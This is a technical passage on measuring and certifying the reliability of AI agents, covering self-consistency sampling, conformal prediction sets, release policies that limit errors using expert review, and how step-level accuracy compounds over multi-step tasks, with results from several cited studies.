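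The same problem arises when the answers vary. Suppose an agent answers one question correctly 80% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 20%. On a second question, the percentages are reversed. Ten attempts at either question will typically split about eight to two, so the operator sees the same 0.8 for both, but the majority answer is usually right for the first and wrong for the second. How often an 8–2 majority is right depends on how many questions of each kind the agent gets, which the operator can't learn from the samples.

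Taking more samples lowers accuracy on the second question. A single answer is right 20% of the time, but the majority of ten is right only about 2% of the time. Mouzouni (2026) proves in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that, with enough samples, the most frequent answer is almost certainly right if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and almost certainly wrong if some wrong answer is more common.

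The gap between agreement and accuracy can be large. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites Ding's measurements of GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When agreement was above 0.8, the model was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, and shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The figures are approximate because the students who collected the data for a graduate course did not record the exact model versions.

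### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

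They also measured how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones, using four models and two sets of questions. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This mostly follows from the definition, because when every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, and a right answer's entropy can't be lower.

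Classifiers that use the model's hidden state detected self-consistent errors better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding the hidden state of a second model given the same answer raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

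Reasoning before answering seems to make the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. If *n* of the answers to a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, the chance that two wrong answers match is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

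If three of five wrong answers match and the other two differ from those and from each other, *C* = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. The average *C* was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both models. For the larger model, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. An operator who turns reasoning on can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but wrong answers to the same question will agree with each other more often. Althoubi also tested seven methods that give more weight to the answers the model seemed surer of. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

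### The reliability level

Mouzouni uses labelled questions to find out how far an operator can trust the most frequent answer. The method needs only the ability to call the agent repeatedly:

1. Collect *n* questions from the work the agent will do, with some way to tell which answers are acceptable.
2. Have the agent answer each question *K* times. Group equivalent answers and rank the groups by frequency, breaking ties at random.
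3. For each question *i*, record the rank $s_i$ of the first acceptable answer. It is 1 if the most frequent answer is acceptable, 2 if only the runner-up is, and infinite if the agent never gave an acceptable answer.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the *n* ranks from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the conformal quantile, *M*.
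5. For a new question, sample *K* answers again and return the *M* most frequent ones as the prediction set.

An answer can count as acceptable if it matches an answer key, if its code passes the tests, or if a reviewer approves it. The method can therefore apply to whether a reviewer accepts an answer without changes, as well as to whether the answer is correct.

Suppose an agent answers 199 labelled questions ten times each. Its most frequent answer is acceptable on 174 of them, and its second most frequent is acceptable on another 10. On the remaining 15, it never gives an acceptable answer. For a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and *k* = 200 × 0.9 = 180. In ascending order, the first 174 ranks are 1 and the next ten are 2, so the 180th is 2 and the system has to return two answers per question.

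The *reliability level* is the highest target at which one answer is enough:

$$\frac{\text{number of questions with } s_i=1}{n+1}=\frac{174}{200}=87\%.$$

At 87%, *k* is exactly 174 and the 174th rank is still 1. The denominator is 200 instead of 199 because the new question counts as one more case.

Mouzouni describes the level as an estimate of how often the most frequent answer is acceptable, not a guaranteed minimum. On a single calibration set, it is too high almost as often as it is too low. For these counts, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 83%, so a company that requires 85% doesn't yet have enough evidence. The level is also almost the same as the plain accuracy of the majority answer, 174/199 = 87.4%. The conformal step adds the prediction sets and their coverage guarantee.

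### Proof of the coverage guarantee

The prediction set for a new question is guaranteed to contain an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. Let $s_{n+1}$ be the rank that the new question would get if someone labelled it.

1. Put all *n* + 1 ranks in order, breaking ties at random. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its rank is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions.
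2. The chance that it lands in the first *k* positions is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1). Since *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α), this chance is at least 1 − α.
3. If the new rank is in the first *k* positions, at most *k* − 1 labelled ranks come before it. The *k*-th smallest labelled rank, which is *M*, must then be at least as large as the new one.
4. So $s_{n+1}\le M$, which for a finite *M* means that an acceptable answer is among the *M* most frequent and therefore in the set.

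In short,

$$\Pr(s_{n+1}\le M)\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

In the example, this is 180/200 = 90%. Ties can only increase coverage. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so the guarantee still holds for a bad agent, but its sets are larger.

It does assume *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled and new questions are equally likely to come in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same stream of work ensures this. The assumption fails if the operator picks difficult questions for labelling, the provider updates the model after calibration, or the agent starts working for a new kind of client. It also fails if the system takes ten samples per question during calibration but three in live use, or if the labels come only from outputs sent to review, as they would in the bookkeeping example without random audits.

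The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so coverage with an operator's particular set can fall below the target. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labelled items, a 90% target and no tied scores, long-run coverage has about an 11% chance of falling below 85%.

### A number for the system, not for one output

The 87% is the reliability level of one agent on one kind of task, not the probability that a particular answer is correct. A unanimous answer and one that won four votes out of ten have the same reliability level because they come from the same system. A confidence report that gave 0.87 for every output would be no more useful for routing than the flat scorer in the ten-invoice example.

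The operator can sort the same 199 questions by agreement and calculate a separate figure for each group. The counts here are invented but add up to the same totals.

| Agreement among ten answers | Questions | Top answer acceptable | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 135 | 129 | 96% |
| 8 or 9 of 10 | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| 7 of 10 or fewer | 26 | 17 | 65% |

An output with eight matching answers would now get 0.74. This is post-hoc calibration with agreement as the raw score, and an operator could use Platt scaling instead of groups. The last row has only 26 questions, too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the table is more useful for routing than the single 87%, because it separates unanimous answers, which fail about 4% of the time, from the rest, which fail about 30% of the time.

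Prediction sets also differ between questions, and an agent can ask a person when a set has several answers, as a robot planner in the next section does. But sets made from the agent's own samples can't contain an answer it never gave. Mouzouni therefore adds a flag, meaning "none of these", after the last answer in each ranking. If the agent never gave an acceptable answer, the flag's position is used as the rank. The guarantee is then that the set contains an acceptable answer or, if the agent never gave one, the flag.

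The flag is crude because it can appear even when all ten answers agree. When *M* is 2, the flag ranks second in that case and goes into the set. All 135 unanimous questions in the example would then carry a warning, including the 129 that the agent got right.

### Results on five benchmarks

Mouzouni tested five models on up to 500 labelled questions per benchmark, taking ten samples per question. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a 90% target. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, BigBench here refers to a film-recommendation task, and HumanEval tests programming.

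| Benchmark | Reliability level | 95% lower bound | *M* | Sets with an acceptable answer | Sets with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 95.3% | 1 | 97.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 92.9% | 1 | 95.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 80.6% | 2 | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| BigBench | 75.4% | 68.9% | 2 | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 70.7% | 72.0% |

On the last three benchmarks, fewer than 90% of the sets contained an acceptable answer. This was mostly because the agent gave no acceptable answer in 20 attempts on 15% of the MMLU questions, 21% of the BigBench questions and 27% of the HumanEval problems. If a set also counts as a success when it carries a needed flag, the rate rises to at least 96%, as the theory requires. But a reviewer learns little from the flag when most sets carry it.

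A model's level on one task is a poor guide to its level on another. Llama 4 Maverick reached 95.4% on GSM8K, slightly above GPT-4.1, but only 66.7% on MMLU, where GPT-4.1 reached 83.4%. All five models are well behind current ones, so these levels are out of date.

Two of the benchmark results also relied on help that a live system might not have. For HumanEval, the grouping step ran the unit tests and put all passing programs in one group. An operator with such tests could run them and skip the voting. For TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 decided which answers were correct, including its own, without seeing reference answers, so the 96.8% depends partly on the model's grading of its own answers.

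Using a model as the judge avoids paying for labels, but a reliability level based on its verdicts could be far too high. When GPT-4.1 judged answers on the other benchmarks, it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark and on which model had answered. It approved 91.5% of its own first HumanEval solutions, but only 64.6% passed the tests.

### What the sampling costs

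Mouzouni estimates that ten GPT-4.1 answers to each of the 3,231 questions cost at most $84, or about 2.6 cents a question. The actual cost was probably a quarter to a third of that. Labelling would add the cost of people's time.

The paper treats repeated sampling as a one-time part of evaluation. But the reliability level describes the most frequent of ten answers, so it applies to live work only if the live system also takes ten samples. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's error rate was 6.4% with a single call and 4.6% when the most frequent of ten answers was used. On MMLU, the rates were 21.2% and 20.4%. An operator who plans to make one call per question should certify single answers instead, which needs only ordinary accuracy testing.

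Stopping early when the first few answers agree saves few samples. A rule that certifies the agent's most likely answer with 95% confidence can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if every answer is the same. A looser rule without that guarantee used about ten samples on average, so it saved nothing over always taking ten.

### Five diagnoses or one probability

An agent working through a long task must repeat the whole task for each extra sample. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated diagnoses with a single confidence figure on records of 546 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of 12 diseases, and a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one recorded for the admission.

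MIRA-v2 is a language-model agent that requests examinations and tests before it names a diagnosis. It worked up each patient five times, and its confidence was how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. Decision2Care uses a model that returns probabilities for listed options and writes no text. It worked up each patient once, then gave the probability that its diagnosis was the patient's main diagnosis.

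| System | Confidence signal | AUROC | Errors in the 269 most confident cases | Cost for all 546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | One probability | 0.831 | 4 | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | Five diagnoses | 0.830 | 9 | $103 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | Five diagnoses | 0.827 | 5 | $346 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | Five diagnoses | 0.870 | 3 | $399 |

The differences in AUROC could be due to chance, so one probability did about as well as five diagnoses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost or less. But each signal predicted its own system's errors, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better on the same agent.

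Bao and colleagues found that agreement across five runs of Decision2Care was little better than chance at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). This was because the system gave the same diagnosis all five times for 451 of the 546 patients, whether or not it was right. An agent with little randomness will show high agreement even when it is wrong. Unanimous answers from MIRA-v2 could also be wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5, even the strictest agreement threshold would have let through at least one wrong diagnosis.

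A confidence figure should fall when the agent has less evidence. To test this, Bao and colleagues reran Decision2Care without the patients' histories, and then with normal findings in place of the results that had pointed to the disease. Diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70 skipped review.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Skipped review | Accuracy of those | Wrong diagnoses that skipped review, per run |
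|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 86.5% | 0.65 | 49.7% | 98.4% | 4.4 |
| No history | 59.4% | 0.54 | 35.1% | 97.5% | 4.8 |
| Key results made normal | 22.2% | 0.38 | 4.2% | 84.3% | 3.6 |

Confidence fell each time, and the gate sent more patients to a clinician. The number of wrong diagnoses that went unreviewed hardly changed, even though the system made almost six times as many errors with the misleading results as with the full record. An operator watching only the automation rate would have seen it fall from about half to 4%, a clear sign that something was wrong.

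A clinician still could not read these figures as probabilities. Bao and colleagues did not assess calibration, but mean confidence was 21 points below accuracy with the full record and 16 points above it with the misleading results. A mapping fitted to full records would raise most scores and probably worsen the overconfidence in the last row.

The researchers did not withhold evidence from MIRA-v2, so the study doesn't show whether agreement would have fallen too. It might not have, because each repeat of the work-up would give the agent the same reports, including any misleading ones. In the main run, Decision2Care let through four wrong diagnoses, and in each case its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. One ultrasound report described findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) in a patient whose recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis.

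### Using agreement without labels

Disagreement between samples is a good reason to review an output, even when the operator has no labels. When answers to a factual question conflict, at least some are usually wrong, and semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well in the tests by Tan and colleagues. An operator who is going to review everything anyway can safely use agreement to decide what to review first, because a poor ranking would only affect the order of review.

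Taking the majority answer is also reasonable when the alternative is taking the first one. It reduced errors slightly on most of the benchmarks, though it can increase them on hard questions. If the budget allows only a few extra calls, some should probably go to a different model, since models from different families seem to share few of their repeated errors. Agreement between two models still doesn't give the probability that the answer is correct.

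Without labels, agreement among the answers doesn't justify skipping review. Repeated errors would get through, because nothing in the samples distinguishes them from correct answers. The operator also can't choose a sensible threshold, because an agreement rate of 0.8 might mean 95% accuracy on one task and 52% on another. Agreement also doesn't show which of two agents is better or whether an update has improved one, because a change that only makes the output less random will raise agreement without making the answers more accurate.

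Reviewers can judge a random sample of about 200 outputs and group their verdicts by how closely the agent's repeated answers agreed. This gives a first indication of whether unanimous answers are reliable enough to release, and it takes little work compared with the review it might replace.

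## Prediction sets and limits on released errors: a robot planner and a financial workflow

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present KnowNo, a planner that uses prediction sets to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask a person. They describe it as the first use of conformal prediction in planning with language models. In one example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and only the plastic one is safe to microwave.

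KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The system asks the model which option is right and records the probability of each letter. Comparing single letters removes the penalty for longer descriptions.
3. The prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
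4. If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and very little to the rest. Both bowls are in the set, so the robot asks which one the user meant.

Ren and colleagues set the cut-off from 400 labelled scenarios, using the same conformal method as Mouzouni's certification but with probabilities instead of ranks. To be 99% confident of meeting an 85% target with their particular calibration set, they had to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling took one and a half hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

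If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set. Coverage of 85% therefore guarantees the right plan in at least 85% of scenarios, including those where the person helped.

### How much help the robot needed

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They adjusted that level until both methods chose the right plan equally often, so that they could compare the methods on human help alone.

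| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Steps on which the robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 58% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% |
| | No help | 41% | 0% |

Across all the experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10–24%. It still asked often, because many instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the models dated from 2023. GPT-3.5, a worse model that favoured options D and E regardless of their content, made KnowNo ask more often but did not lead to more wrong plans. In a version of the kitchen task without the physical robot, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 still found the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

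The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. The earlier examples of doctors and code reviewers suggest that this is optimistic.

### What a set adds to a confidence report

Unlike a single probability, a prediction set lists the alternatives that are still plausible. A person can quickly answer a question like "plastic bowl or metal bowl?" Most of the clinicians LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of information about ambiguous cases.

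But a set doesn't give the probability of any answer in it, and its coverage target, like Mouzouni's reliability level, is the same for every output. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a figure that can differ between outputs, which is the highest coverage target at which the set still has only one item. The conformal literature calls this figure "confidence", an unfortunate name because the figure ranks outputs but is not the probability that an answer is right.

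### Why a one-item set is not 90% likely to be right

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 invoices into two categories, using prediction sets with 90% coverage. Of the invoices, 600 are routine and 400 are hard, for example because they involve an unusual prepayment rule.

| Invoices | Both categories in the set | One category, right | One category, wrong | Coverage | Accuracy of one-item sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
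| Routine (600) | 0 | 588 | 12 | 98% | 98% |
| Hard (400) | 200 | 112 | 88 | 78% | 56% |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 700 | 100 | 90% | 87.5% |

The sets contain the right category for exactly 90% of the invoices, as promised. But when the set for a hard invoice has only one category, that category is right only 56% of the time. The average still reaches 90% because the sets for routine invoices are right more often.

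Even over all the invoices, one-item sets are right less than 90% of the time. A set with both categories can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall on the 800 invoices with one-item sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula for problems with two possible answers. If ε is the share of sets that miss the right answer, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{one item})=\frac{\varepsilon-\Pr(\text{empty set})}{\Pr(\text{one item})}.$$

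Here that is 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%. If only 20% of the sets had one item, half of those would be wrong at the same 90% coverage. The formula is exact when the system learns the right answer after each case and recalibrates, and approximate when the calibration set is fixed. An operator can use it to estimate the error rate of one-item sets without labelling new cases, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the calibration set.

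With more than two possible answers, a set containing several answers can still leave out the correct one, so the formula gives only an upper limit. In KnowNo's kitchen test, 13% of plans failed and the robot acted alone in 33% of trials. Its error rate when acting alone could therefore have been anywhere from 0% to about 39% (13/33).

Calibrating routine and hard invoices separately would help if the operator could tell them apart in advance. To reach 90% coverage on the hard ones, the system could miss only 40 of them instead of 88, so it would return both categories more often. The guarantee would still be an average over all hard invoices.

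Ren and colleagues suggested designing sets to have one item as often as possible, to reduce requests for help. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this, and often cuts the share of sets with more than one item by a large fraction, such as 20%, while the average set grows only slightly. That saves reviewers' time, but the coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate of the one-item sets. An operator who wants to limit errors among released outputs has to test that rate directly.

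### Testing a release policy

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops such a test for a common type of agent. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, gives it feedback and a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises its answer and the verifier scores it again. A release policy consists of a threshold and a maximum number of attempts. Answers that reach the threshold within that limit go out without review, and experts handle the other tasks.

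Raising the threshold doesn't always make the released answers more accurate, and Cho and Sun give an example in which it increases the error rate. Answers that pass only after extra attempts can also be less accurate. On a set of hard questions with a threshold of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed only on a later attempt.

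Their method therefore tests each policy on experts' judgements:

1. The operator lists the candidate policies and chooses an error limit α and a risk δ of selecting a policy that breaks the limit.
2. The workflow runs on pilot tasks, each with a threshold picked at random. When an answer passes, an expert judges it. This continues until there are *n* judgements.
3. For each policy, the operator counts the judged answers that the policy would have released (*R*) and how many of those were wrong (*B*). The test calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

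$$p=\Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(R,\alpha)\le B\bigr).$$

4. The method approves policies with a small enough *p*. The standard is stricter than for a single test, because with many candidates one could pass by luck.
5. Among the approved policies, the method selects the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If it approves none, experts handle every task.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy's error rate among released answers is at most α. This holds even though the method uses the same judgements to approve policies and to choose between them. The method needs no assumption about how good the verifier is, but the models must stay the same after the pilot, and new tasks must come from the same source as the pilot tasks.

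As with Mouzouni's method, the judgement can also be whether the expert would accept the answer without modification.

### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. Answering them often requires finding figures in several tables and calculating with them. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and GPT-6 Luna verified them, with up to ten attempts per question. The share of correct answers rose from 53.6% after one attempt to 78.3% after two and 88.7% after ten. The researchers had set a 5% error limit, with δ at 10%, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the limit even after ten attempts.

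The researchers selected from 30 candidate policies, each combining a threshold of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 with a limit of one to ten attempts. They repeated the selection 30 times with different pilot questions and tested each selected policy on the same 1,000 held-out questions. They also tested simple rules that use no expert judgements and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Release rule | Expert judgements | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
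|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method (average) | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| | 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | None | 1.30% | 0% |

The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% is in the average over 30 runs. A single operator would have seen a jump from 0% to 25%, because the method nearly always selected either no policy or the same one (a score of 1.00 within ten attempts), which releases 25% of answers. With 1,000 judgements, the method selected that policy in 3 of the 30 runs, and experts kept all the work in the other 27. With 5,000, it selected the policy in 29 runs. More judgements made it more likely that there would be enough evidence to use the workflow, but didn't make the workflow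 better.

This also explains why the error rate barely changes. It is essentially the result of one policy on one set of questions, where 3 of 250 released answers were wrong. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still below the limit.

### Why it took thousands of judgements

Under these settings, the test approves the selected policy after about 88 judged answers with no errors, 128 with one error or 163 with two. A pilot collected 1,000 judgements, but too few were relevant because most concerned answers that had passed the two lower thresholds. Based on the published release rates, at most about 13% of the judgements would have concerned answers scoring 1.00.

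An operator who had decided in advance to test only the 1.00 threshold could have used far fewer judgements. If the true error rate is 1.2%, about 200 judgements would give a 90% chance of approval, although the workflow would have to attempt about 800 questions to produce them. That choice of threshold is easy to see in hindsight, but the difference suggests that an operator should use a small, separate trial to narrow the list of candidate thresholds before paying for thousands of judgements.

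At an automation rate of 25%, the operator saves one review for every four tasks, so the saved reviews offset the 5,000 judgements after 20,000 tasks. The judgements add less work if experts would have had to do the pilot tasks anyway.

The closer a policy's error rate is to the limit, the more judgements it takes to approve it. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 judgements for a policy five points below the limit and 16,300 for a policy one point below. They prove that no method can avoid this, even if it chooses which answers to send to experts. Halving the margin generally requires about four times as many judgements.

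A workflow can therefore be good enough even when no one can show that it is. On 1,676 harder questions, the policy that required a score of 1.00 had an error rate of 1.5% in the calibration data. Even with 800 judgements, the method never approved this policy in 30 runs under a 5% limit, but it did in 22 of 30 under a 10% limit.

The "expert" judgements in the study came from an automatic grader that the researchers corrected with the help of an AI tool, checking unclear cases themselves. No financial experts took part, and real reviewers would disagree more often.

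The 5% limit also applies to the policy as a whole, not to each answer. Like a one-item set, a released answer to a hard question could be much less reliable than the average. *Available Guardrails* (2026) considers a separate limit for each group of outputs, with all the limits holding at once, and examines whether the available data can support so many guarantees. If an operator wants 90% confidence that ten groups all have error rates below 5%, and divides the permitted 10% risk equally among them, each group needs at least 90 judged answers without an error, or 900 in total.

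### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A guarantee of "at most 10% errors" could refer to any of three quantities. The last column shows their values in the invoice example, assuming the system releases every invoice with a one-item set.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sets that miss the right answer, as a share of all cases | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Joint bound | Outputs that are wrong and released, as a share of all cases | 100/1,000 = 10% |
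| Bound on released errors | Wrong outputs, as a share of released ones | 100/800 = 12.5% |

If a system acts only when its prediction set supports a single decision, coverage gives a joint bound, which limits how often the system both acts and is wrong. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) shows this for engineering tests such as whether a car's drag is below a limit. A fast model predicts a range for the drag. If the whole range is on one side of the limit, the engineer uses that result, and otherwise runs a slow, accurate simulation. The fast model's result can be wrong only if the range misses the true drag, so 90% coverage limits these errors to 10% of all cases. The actual figure can be much lower, because a true value outside the range is often on the same side of the limit as the range.

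A joint bound becomes less informative about the released outputs as the automation rate falls:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{released})=\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong and released})}{\text{automation rate}}.$$

With a joint bound of 5%, up to 6.25% of the released outputs can be wrong if the system releases 80% of its work, and up to 20% if it releases 25%. If it releases only 5%, they could all be wrong. Cho and Sun's guarantee avoids this by limiting the error rate among released outputs. At an automation rate of 25%, their 5% limit also keeps wrong releases below 1.25% of all tasks.

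Joint bounds are common in practice. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits the errors of a combined human–AI system and counts every case that goes to a person as correct. The system keeps learning from the reviewers' answers and needed 25–81% fewer human judgements than the alternatives tested. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares a joint bound with prediction sets on MASSIVE, a dataset for sorting user requests by intent. Sets with 90% coverage contained 1.67 intents on average. With the joint bound, the system gave a single answer to 94% of requests, with a guarantee that at most 6.3% of all requests would get a wrong answer.

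Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, aimed for a 5% joint bound in a system that sends business queries to cheap language models first and passes uncertain answers to more expensive ones. On their benchmark, 4.2% of queries got an inadequate answer that the system didn't pass on, rising to 8.1% when the queries came from a different field. They warn that the bound holds only on average and fails when the work changes. Their derivation also seems to have a gap. They set the cut-off so that about 95% of *adequate* answers pass, which limits unnecessary escalation but doesn't by itself limit how many inadequate answers get through. The measured 4.2% is therefore better evidence than the formula.

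A joint bound suits an organisation concerned with the total number of errors it causes, such as a bank that has to compensate every customer who gets wrong advice. A bound on released errors suits people who rely on the released outputs, because it limits the share of those outputs that are wrong. If a confidence report includes a guarantee, it should specify which of the three it is and give the automation rate, so that readers can convert one bound into another.

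### Do sets help people decide?

Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that coverage has only a "murky" connection to what a decision maker wants to achieve. A decision maker can combine a calibrated probability directly with how bad each outcome would be, but a set doesn't show which of its items are more credible. People may also think the average guarantee applies to the case in front of them, which is the mistake in the invoice example.

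Suppose an agent's prediction set for a sick child contains a stomach bug and diabetic ketoacidosis. A doctor weighing a hospital visit against the danger of waiting would want to know whether the chance of ketoacidosis is 40% or 1%, but the set would be the same in both cases.

The strongest reply comes from a result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025), which Hullman and colleagues discuss. For a risk-averse decision maker, the best way to use a set is to choose the action whose worst outcome, over all the items in the set, is least bad. The doctor would then send the child to hospital without needing to know the exact chance. If the sets have 90% coverage, the outcome will be no worse than that worst case at least 90% of the time, so coverage has a clear meaning for this kind of decision. However, if most sets include a dangerous but unlikely diagnosis, the rule will send most children to hospital.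 A clinic that has to weigh unnecessary hospital visits against missed diagnoses still needs probabilities.

The objection is also weaker when software uses the set without anyone having to interpret it. KnowNo and the engineering example apply a fixed rule, and the joint bound follows from coverage. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, accepts that coverage doesn't determine how often such a rule acts or how often it is wrong when it does, and proposes measuring both on labelled cases not used for calibration. For the invoices, an operator could check 200 one-item sets. If 25 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 12.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 18%. The operator could put that figure directly in the confidence report.

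A system can also use both kinds of guarantee. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) builds a set, then automatically picks one answer from it if that answer passes a second test with its own error limit. The other cases can go to a person, who could start from the set. The combined error limit requires an assumption that coverage alone doesn't.

Hullman and colleagues also cite evidence that people choose better when they can pick only from the set, which suggests that a shortlist can help even someone who misunderstands its coverage. But with 90% coverage, one set in ten lacks the right answer, and a reviewer who must choose from one of those sets will be wrong. KnowNo avoids this by letting the person stop the robot, and a review screen could do so with a "none of these" button.

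## Multi-step agents: one probability for the whole task

An agent that repairs software or rebooks a flight may take dozens of steps, and any of them can go wrong. The operator needs one probability that the whole task will succeed. That probability can't be calculated from the confidence figures for each step alone.

### Twenty steps at 0.95

Suppose each task takes twenty steps and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Suppose also that errors are independent (one error makes no other more or less likely) and final (no later step repairs them). The task then succeeds only if all twenty steps are right, which has a probability of

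$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

Over 100 such tasks the agent takes 2,000 steps and makes about 100 errors. The number of failed tasks depends on where those errors fall. If every task contains exactly one, all 100 tasks fail. If all the errors are in five tasks where every step is wrong, the other 95 succeed. Independent errors fall between these extremes. When errors are final and step *i* is right with probability $p_i$, the general limits are

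$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all steps right})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

If each of three steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the probability that all three are correct is between 0.85 and 0.95, so the step probabilities are fairly informative. With twenty such steps, the range widens to between 0 and 0.95.

When errors share a cause, they cluster in fewer tasks, so the agent completes more tasks than it would if errors were independent. An agent that misunderstands a client's instructions may get many steps wrong on that client's task and few on others. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on nine 20-step tasks in ten and 59% on the tenth. Its average is still 95%, but it completes about 74% of tasks, compared with 36% if it had the same 95% accuracy on every task.

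Repairing errors also raises the task's probability of success. If the agent finds and repairs half of its errors, each step leaves a lasting error 2.5% of the time, and the task succeeds with probability 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60. Repairing 80% of errors raises this to 0.82, and repairing 95% to 0.95.

However, shared causes can make recovery less effective. Suppose a second model checks the agent's work and catches 95% of errors in a test, so the operator expects 95% of tasks to succeed. If the checker shares some of the agent's misunderstandings and misses half of the real errors, only 60% will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, and that one agent's hallucination can become an accepted premise for the next.

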